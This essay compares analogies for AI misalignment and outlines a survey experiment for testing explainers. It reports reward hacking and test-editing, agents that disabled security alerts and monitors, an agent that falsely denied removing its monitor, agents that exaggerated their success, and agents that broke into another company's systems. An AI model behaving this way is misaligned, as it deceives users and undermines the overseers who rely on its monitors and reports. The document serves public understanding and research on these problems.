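| Genie | The AI system | It can act quickly and powerfully without sharing the wisher's values | A genie's character is fixed, while developers can retrain or restrict an AI system |
| Literal reading | A shortcut that satisfies the request or score | Edited tests do pass | The system may be able to state what the user meant |
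| Regret | The harm or the useless result | The damage may be hard to undo | Midas sees the gold at once, while a programmer may never discover the edited tests |

The second row causes much of the confusion. The analogy describes an agent that misunderstands its instructions if the wish is a user's request, but if the wish is a training score, it describes an agent whose developers rewarded the wrong thing, which is closer to the burning-building example. Neither version describes the agent in the coin game, which learned the wrong aim even though its developers rewarded the right thing. None of these tales includes a genie that grants a good wish faithfully for years and is then found to have been pursuing a different aim.

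### Models that cheat and know what the user wanted

In 2025, METR monitored the reasoning that AI models wrote out while working on its tests, and catalogued cases of reward hacking. Models that had gamed a task could say that this was not what the user wanted. METR (2025) concluded that the systems cheated despite being aware that this was "not in line with user intentions".

This is strong evidence against comparing AI to a genie that cannot grasp what people mean. "Aware" may be slightly too strong, because a model that can describe the user's wishes may not have used that knowledge when it chose the shortcut. Some evidence also suggests that models sometimes treat shortcuts as acceptable. Rogero quotes the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s finding that 72% of cheating episodes included a written rationale, which suggests that the models often presented their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

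METR also tried adding instructions to a task. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

Nothing in the table suggests that clearer wording solved the problem, but the table also doesn't show that asking for the intended method made cheating worse. The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 attempts per instruction, and with so few attempts even the gap between 70% and 95% could be due to chance.

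The table shows how persistent cheating could be in 2025, but it does not describe every model. Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small tasks with a single instruction. Developers have also begun to train models explicitly to follow the user's intention, and the genie analogy would fit a model that had learned this less well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taken care to teach the model "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

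### An agent that denied removing its monitor

A month later, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat program, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

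This case fits the genie analogy almost perfectly, and Raghavan and Schneier could use it as an example of a Dionysus genie. The instruction was about chat messages during a search, but the agent also applied it to security warnings. A colleague would have understood the instruction's limits without being told.

The other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, begins the same way. An agent was moving a program to a new system and had a reference version to copy. The reference had no monitor, so the agent removed the program's monitor to make the two match. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model behind this agent as GPT-6 Astra, the one OpenAI had taught to respect the user's intention.

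Literal obedience explains the removal but not the denial, because the user had not asked for a false report and nothing in the reference version required one. The genies in these tales carry out the wish and let the wisher see the result, and the monkey's paw does not hide the son's death.

The denial may have been an error rather than an attempt to deceive, since language models also make false statements about their work by mistake. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards before weakening them, so neither had overlooked the question. Astra had also been harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether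 it could evade oversight, which makes a tendency to evade monitoring harder to dismiss as an explanation.

More than one agent has given false reports. Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce, which searched records of people's real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. Readers who have learned to worry only about how they word a request would have no particular reason to check the agent's account of what it did.

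### False beliefs that the analogy may leave

The false beliefs described here are inferred from the content of the genie story and from research on how other analogies mislead people. They don't come from an experiment on readers of genie stories, so they may not match what those readers conclude.

People are most likely to conclude from the genie analogy that careful wording is the cure. Most already know the tale's moral, "be careful what you wish for", and some writers on AI repeat it. Berens (2026), in *AIs are genies*, writes that genie stories are about "successful and unsuccessful prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to AI systems. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, also introduces the danger as a failure to wish carefully enough, but goes on to describe Russell's very different remedy.

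The analogy's leading defenders reject this moral. Yudkowsky says that seriously trying to write perfectly worded wishes is futile, except to illustrate how not to think about the problem. Raghavan and Schneier argue that no one can list every caveat, and borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. People normally understand each other because they share a situation and a culture, not because they speak with legal precision.

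These replies are good, but they require readers to draw the opposite lesson from the one they learned as children. Wording also matters in ways the tale doesn't suggest. Rogero describes "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Learning to cheat this way can make a model more likely to deceive people or sabotage safety research. Permission to cheat reduces that effect, whereas someone who gave a genie the same permission would expect it to behave worse. Researchers do not fully understand why the permission helps.

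Readers may also come to believe that AI systems do not understand us. Yudkowsky and Bensinger would answer that their genie understands perfectly well. But Raghavan and Schneier partly endorse the belief, writing of AI that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills". METR's results are evidence against this as a general claim. It is easier to defend the milder claim that a system can state the user's intention on a coding task but fails to apply that understanding consistently when it acts, or lacks it altogether in less familiar situations. AISafety.info's explainer, which introduces misalignment with Midas, genies and golems, is more cautious. It notes that language models appear to understand human intent and that experts still debate how much this reduces the danger.

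The belief that AI systems will fail through misunderstanding matters because it makes progress in language look like progress in safety. People who hold it will relax when a chatbot gives a sensible answer about a burning building, but the models that misbehaved in METR's tests could have given sensible answers too.

AI agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions not to cheat, and Rogero reports that some refer to those instructions in their reasoning while breaking them. This also conflicts with the analogy of a genie bound to obey, which suggests that AI systems always do what they are told. Defenders of the analogy can reply that such a system is still obeying its training, though not the user. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay this way, as describing a genie that "doesn't care" what its makers intended because it cares too much about the objective they gave it.

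That reply saves the analogy but makes it easy to misunderstand, because a user who hears that the genie obeys will naturally assume that it obeys the person holding the lamp. The reply also doesn't account for aims that nobody rewarded on purpose, such as running to the spot where the coin used to be. A defender could more reasonably say that one story need not cover every kind of failure. AISafety.info, for example, uses genies to illustrate badly specified goals, and uses other stories, such as *Ex Machina*, to illustrate machines whose aims bring them into conflict with people.

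Finally, the story may persuade readers that the user is to blame. Midas was greedy, and the apprentice used magic he had not mastered, so the solution seems to be wiser users. Raghavan and Schneier reject this, arguing that when a system betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, that is "the AI's misbehavior, not the user's". They also want the public to have a say in how companies build these systems.

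But blaming the AI system still leaves out the people who trained it. NIST says that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In a harmless example from Rogero, OpenAI used a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the scoring model happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT learned to mention them more often, and OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. Because the habit came from training and not from users' wishes, users could not have prevented it by wishing more carefully.

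### A genie with a training record

A writer could change the story to avoid most of these problems. In an invented version, a company trains genies to build palaces and sends an inspector, who looks only from the street, to award points for each one. The genies learn that a painted front with nothing behind it earns as many points as a real palace and takes much less work. Years later, a woman buys a lamp and asks for a palace with forty rooms. The genie knows that she wants real rooms, but it gives her a painted front and, when she asks whether there are any rooms behind it, says that there are forty.

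This genie understands the request but does not obey it. Better wording would not have helped the woman, because the fault was in the company's inspections. A reader could also work out that a sensible remedy is to send inspectors inside, and could see why the genie's own report is not enough. The story still does not explain aims that arise even when the inspections are sound.

The new version also loses much of what made the genie useful. Readers know that genies grant wishes but not how companies train genies, so the writer has to explain the inspector, the points and the painted fronts before using the comparison to explain AI. Most readers already know about builders who cut corners where the inspector never looks, so that comparison needs less explanation.

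## Other analogies for misalignment and how to test an explainer

Writers who find the genie analogy unsatisfactory compare AI to the product of human evolution, something that grows, a tiger cub, a student who games an exam, an employee with a private agenda, or an alien or new species. As with the genie, we can ask what each analogy gets right, what false belief it may leave people with, and what remedy it suggests.

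| Comparison | What it gets right | False belief it may leave | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Selecting for a result can produce desires that merely went along with it | Training is as blind as nature, so nobody can influence what a system learns | Stop, or find ways to see what training has produced |
| "Grown, not built" | Nobody writes a line of code for each action | The system develops by itself, so nobody is responsible | Control the conditions of training and test the result |
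| Tiger cub | A weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence about a strong one | AI has a predator's instincts | Cage it, or do not raise it |
| Student gaming an exam | A high score can come without the skill, even if the student knows what the teacher wants | The system is lazy or afraid of failing | Better exams and supervision |
| Employee with a private agenda | Good work under review does not prove loyalty | The aim came from outside, and better treatment might change it | Audits and limited access |
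| Alien or new species | Intuitions about people may not predict its behaviour | AI is a single creature that surpasses people at everything | Keep it out, or prepare a defence |

The false beliefs in the table are guesses based on how people think about tigers, students and so on. None of the experiments described here compared the effects of these analogies on readers.

### Evolution, breeding and growth

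Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on evolution as an analogy. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for their book, asks why so many people like junk food. It answers that our ancestors had to eat before they were clever enough to understand nutrition, so genes gave them taste buds linked to a feeling of reward. Sweetness used to be a good sign of energy, but a modern sweetener provides the taste without the energy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarizes the book's argument with another example, sex with contraception. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would have struggled to predict that humans would want either.

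The sugar analogy explains the agent in the coin game well. A taste for sugar was correlated with survival, much as running to a particular spot was correlated with reaching the coin, and both correlations later stopped holding.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* challenges the evolution analogy. In it, Quintin Pope argues that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for pursuing it, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly in their training. That is a real difference, although the models METR tested could describe what users wanted and still cheated. Pope also argues that each person learns from their own rewards from birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separately trained systems than one system that was trained and then released into a new environment.

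Some critics prefer to compare training to selective breeding, because a breeder, unlike nature, chooses which traits to favour. Others reply that a dog breeder starts with an animal whose basic character is already known, while AI developers do not, and that developers can select only for traits they know how to measure. Breeding is probably the better analogy for a general audience. Many people misunderstand natural selection, but most know that breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe.

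Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humans were "grown, not crafted", and apply the same idea to AI. This corrects a belief that Rethink Priorities encountered, that AI does only what it was programmed to do. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point by contrasting AI with Google Maps, whose designers decided what it should look like and wrote code to match.

Describing AI as "grown" can suggest that nobody chose to make it, because plants grow without anyone deciding that they should. The podcast Many Minds (2026) mentions researchers who say that AI is entering its "adolescence", which makes bad behaviour sound like a phase that will pass. A writer can avoid these implications by saying who grew the model and how, for example that a company grew it by rewarding some of its attempts and not others.

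### Cubs, cheats, employees and aliens

Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub that may kill its owner when it grows up. Cotra has repeated a version with a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. People can learn from both versions not to rely on the good behaviour of a system that is still too weak to do much harm. But a tiger is dangerous because of its ancestry, and nothing in the story corresponds to a badly chosen training score. A reader who takes the story literally will want stronger containment and will see no point in changing how developers train AI.

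The cheating student is a much better match for the agent that edited the tests, because a student who memorizes leaked answers knows that the teacher wanted them to learn the subject. Readers also know the remedies, such as setting fresh questions, watching the room and asking to see the working, and each has a counterpart in AI. They may also know that punishing cheats can teach them to hide their cheating better, and Hu and colleagues warn about the same problem in AI training.

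The weakness of this analogy is that a student has a character before the exam and may cheat out of laziness or fear. For an AI system, the training that tests it also forms its character. A writer could instead describe a student who learned everything, including what to care about, by sitting millions of exams.

Cotra's young businessperson analogy, which Wilson tested, is the best-known version of the employee analogy. A child inherits a large company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some only want to please the child, and others want the company for their own purposes, but candidates of all three kinds can do well in the interview. Unlike the genie analogy, this one distinguishes a system that seeks approval from one with some other aim.

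*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that calling AI an "agent" draws policymakers' attention to incentives and to the problem of writing contracts that cover everything. Both are useful to consider, but someone hired as an agent already has aims, so readers may conclude that a developer only has to choose the right candidate, when the developer's own training produced the AI's aims.

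Stuart Russell has likened building highly capable AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and serve us. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that some future AI may resemble an individual creature with its own goals, but doubts that most powerful systems will. He also objects to the idea that AI with a bigger "brain" would dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees, because ability is not a single quantity. Even top mathematicians can each prove theorems that the others cannot. AI has become much more capable since 2023, so his argument is less reassuring than it was, but it is still a good reason not to rank minds by size.

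AI systems also learn from human writing, which an alien would not have done. Some researchers compare AI to a more specific alien, the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Barak jokes that the shoggoth is the perfect metaphor because nobody knows what one is, so everyone can agree that AI is one.

### Whether to use analogies at all

In 2024, Barnett argued against most analogies for AI risk because people mistake them for evidence. He asked why Cotra's analogy used a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on its owner, but not that this is likely. Barnett suspects that people often choose an analogy for the feeling it evokes, and that it leaves the audience with a detailed but false picture. He would rather they argued directly about how AI systems work.

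Barnett instead expects AI systems to develop within human society, learn from human data and face constant inspection, which he called a simple extension of current trends. A commenter replied that this forecast also rests on intuition, because nobody has a good theory of how these systems think. An analogy at least makes the speaker's assumptions obvious. The reply has some force against forecasts about future AI, but less against explanations of past events. An explainer can show why an agent edited a test file by describing the scoring directly, without comparing the agent to a chimpanzee.

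According to Selwyn's *AI … Minding Our Language*, Melanie Mitchell's 2024 essay in *Science* objects to metaphors that treat AI as a mind, including standard terms such as "machine learning", because they encourage people to give AI work that needs a human, such as counselling. Mitchell would prefer metaphors that present AI as a computation that simulates particular tasks. Hou and colleagues found small effects from a single article, but that does not rule out larger effects from terms people have heard for decades.

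Maas takes a more favourable view. His review lists 55 analogies and describes what each one emphasizes. "Black box", for example, draws attention to how hard AI is to understand, but can hide the human decisions behind a system. Maas recommends asking which features an analogy highlights, which it hides, what other analogies were available and what each would mean for regulation.

The choice of analogy can matter a great deal in court. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared the programs to an inspector who only takes measurements of art, which would make a copyright claim much weaker. Maas's evidence about public opinion is less convincing. It includes the 2011 experiment that described crime as either a beast or a virus, and later studies found a considerably smaller effect.

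The best argument for analogies is that newcomers need a starting point. Maas points out that the public and policymakers may have little time to learn about a new technology or little knowledge of it. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, which collects points for and against each comparison, says it can help to explain a new concept by how it resembles and differs from a familiar one. People who get no analogy from a writer will probably think of ordinary software or the Terminator, so a writer's analogy only has to be better than those.

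Barak suggests a sensible compromise: comparing one aspect of AI, rather than AI as a whole, to something else. Even experts need this caution. Barak thinks human learning is a good metaphor for how AI systems learn, and that metaphor implies that they should benefit from starting with easy lessons and moving on to harder ones. But as of 2023, he had not seen a convincing demonstration that they do.

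### Advice from the FrameWorks Institute

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives campaigners the most detailed advice on how to describe AI. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI is not conscious. It also recommends explaining that people are involved at every stage, and that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases.

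In December 2026, the institute's chief executive applied this advice to recent events. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Kendall-Taylor (2026) criticizes senators for saying that Congress cannot keep up with AI. He argues that this makes AI sound unstoppable, and people see little point in regulating something they can't stop. He also objects to politicians who described the agents in the Hugging Face break-in as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*. If people see the agents as villains, the obvious response is to catch and punish them, and they forget about the company that built the agents. Kendall-Taylor recommends explaining that people make these products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can hold companies in check as they do in any other industry.

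The advice draws on interviews, focus groups and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages or, in the control groups, nothing. The FrameWorks Institute reports these changes compared with the control groups:

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (not significant) |
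| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |

Two messages about the people behind AI also reduced the belief that AI does not need humans, by 4.42% and 6.23%, though one result was only marginally significant.

The effects are modest, and some may be due to chance. Comparing 32 messages with a control group on five sets of questions makes 160 tests, and about eight of those would look significant by chance. The institute describes no correction for this. Because the control groups read nothing, the results also cannot show whether "echo" works better than a plain sentence about biased data. The researchers also asked about support for policies, but the results they present to support their advice cover only beliefs about AI. The claim in the FrameWorks Institute toolkit that talking about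 power increases support for regulation seems to rest mainly on interviews.

The bigger difficulty for a writer on misalignment is that all the messages were about bias and who controls AI. Comparing AI to an echo explains why a hiring program might repeat old prejudices, but not why an agent edits tests, which can result from how it is scored rather than from its data. In focus groups and interviews, some participants who had feared an AI takeover seemed reassured to hear that AI is not conscious. The institute counts this as a success because it wants to move the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns". But a system can pursue the wrong aim without being conscious, so these participants may have been reassured for a bad reason.

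The institute acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical detail and that saying AI is not conscious might make people think it is objective. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers a term that better allows for misalignment. It defines an "agentic tool" as a system that can pursue goals with some independence, within limits that people set, without having human motives.

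A writer can follow much of Kendall-Taylor's advice and still explain misalignment, for example by writing, "OpenAI put hundreds of AI agents through a test, and they broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored." This sentence names the company responsible and gives the likely reason without portraying the agents as villains.

### A test that a writer could run

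A survey experiment could show what an explainer actually teaches. Suppose a writer wants to explain the agent that edited the tests, and randomly assigns people to read one of these texts:

- **Control:** a plain account of what the agent did and how its training rewarded it.
- **One analogy:** the same account, with a comparison to a student who games an exam.
- **Several analogies:** the same account, with the student, the employee and the badly trained dog, and a sentence on where each comparison fails.

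The third text follows the method that Spiro and colleagues recommended for medical students. The writer should add neutral details to the shorter texts so that all three take about as long to read. The plain account is the control, so the experiment measures what the analogies add. A fourth group could read about something unrelated, which would show whether the plain account teaches anything by itself.

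Participants would first explain in their own words why the agent edited the tests. Two people who do not know which text each participant read would then count the answers that mention fear, resentment or a planted line of code. Next, participants would predict what happens in new cases and choose a remedy:

| New case | What goes wrong | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains an AI to handle complaints and scores it on how many it closes | It closes complaints without solving them | Score it on whether customers' problems were solved |
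| A robot learns to set fragile goods aside, but in training they always came in blue boxes | It ignores fragile goods in red boxes | Train it with boxes of many colours |
| A user asks an assistant to delete "the old files", meaning last year's drafts | It also deletes old contracts | Have it ask before deleting anything |

The test cases must have different remedies. Otherwise, someone who had learned only that "the score was wrong" could get full marks. The score was right in the robot's case, as it was in the coin game.

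The writer would ask participants separately how worried they are about AI and how strongly they support specific measures. The measures should include outside audits, a ban on coding agents and lessons for users in how to word requests, since each appeals to people with a different idea of what causes misalignment. A month later, the writer would repeat these questions with the same people and give them new cases with the same structure, so that they could not rely on remembering their earlier answers.

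The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of *d* = 0.15 is a reasonable target, since the average advantage of stories over other messages was about 0.14. For a question that 40% of the control group answer correctly, it means a rise to about 47%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power). The sum in brackets is 2.802, and its square is about 7.85. Doubling that gives 15.70, and dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 698 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of *d*, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

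Some participants will not return after a month. If 30% drop out, the writer has to start with 698 ÷ 0.7, or about 998 people per group and 2,994 in all. Comparing every pair of texts takes three tests, and strictly correcting for that raises the requirement to about 931 people per group before allowing for dropouts. The FrameWorks Institute paid people $2.50 each for a pilot survey. At that rate, 2,994 people would cost about $7,500, plus the recruitment site's fees and the follow-up. That is a lot for one journalist but affordable for an organization that spends far more on a video.

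The writer should decide before testing what result would lead them to drop an analogy. Suppose the single analogy raises the share of readers who choose the right remedy from 40% to 47%, but also raises the share who think the agent was afraid from 10% to 25%. If the text with several analogies results in 46% choosing the right remedy and 12% thinking the agent was afraid, it is clearly the better choice, even if the single analogy leaves readers more worried. A writer who can't run such a test could still ask a dozen people to read a draft aloud and explain the agent's behaviour, which might reveal the worst misunderstandings.

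### Whether a misleading story is ever justified

A test might also show that a misleading story is the most persuasive. Suppose a story about a resentful machine wins more support for outside audits than an accurate account does, and the writer believes audits could prevent a catastrophe.

The case for telling people an inaccurate story is stronger than it may seem. Every explanation for beginners leaves things out, and the FrameWorks Institute openly chose a simple definition over a complete one. Most readers will never train an AI system, so a wrong idea about its motives may do them no harm if they support the right policy. People also accept some inaccuracy in emergencies. Someone who shouts "Fire!" to clear a building during a gas leak has said something false, but has probably done the right thing. If the danger from AI is as great as some researchers believe, a writer who insists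 on accuracy while an important law fails could seem self-indulgent.

But shouting "Fire!" works because everyone has to do only one thing, immediately. Public decisions about AI will continue for years, and people will judge each new proposal by what they believe about the cause of misalignment. Someone who supports audits because they think machines are resentful may later prefer a law requiring companies to treat AI systems kindly. The writer may also be wrong about audits, and readers with a false picture are less able to notice.

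A misleading story also makes it harder for readers to decide for themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that seeing a human-like mind in AI can undermine people's ability to form their own judgements. A writer who encourages that illusion to win support for a law is treating readers as a means to pass it. Most readers would presumably object if they found out, and they may well find out. Journalists checked the story of the hired CAPTCHA solver against the transcripts, and anyone who had used it to argue for regulation then had to defend the story's omissions as well as the regulation.

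To tell whether an explainer simplifies or misleads, a writer can ask whether readers who later learned the missing details would still accept the explanation and the remedy. An explainer can leave out which programming language the agent used and still pass this test, but it fails if it leaves out that researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human, because the story was supposed to show what GPT-4 would do unprompted.

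The evidence also suggests that campaigners have to choose between accuracy and persuasion less often than they might fear. Stories have only a small advantage over other messages, and no experiment described here found that attributing a false motive to a machine increased support for audits. A writer who misleads readers would therefore be sure to harm their understanding, in return for a benefit that nobody has measured.
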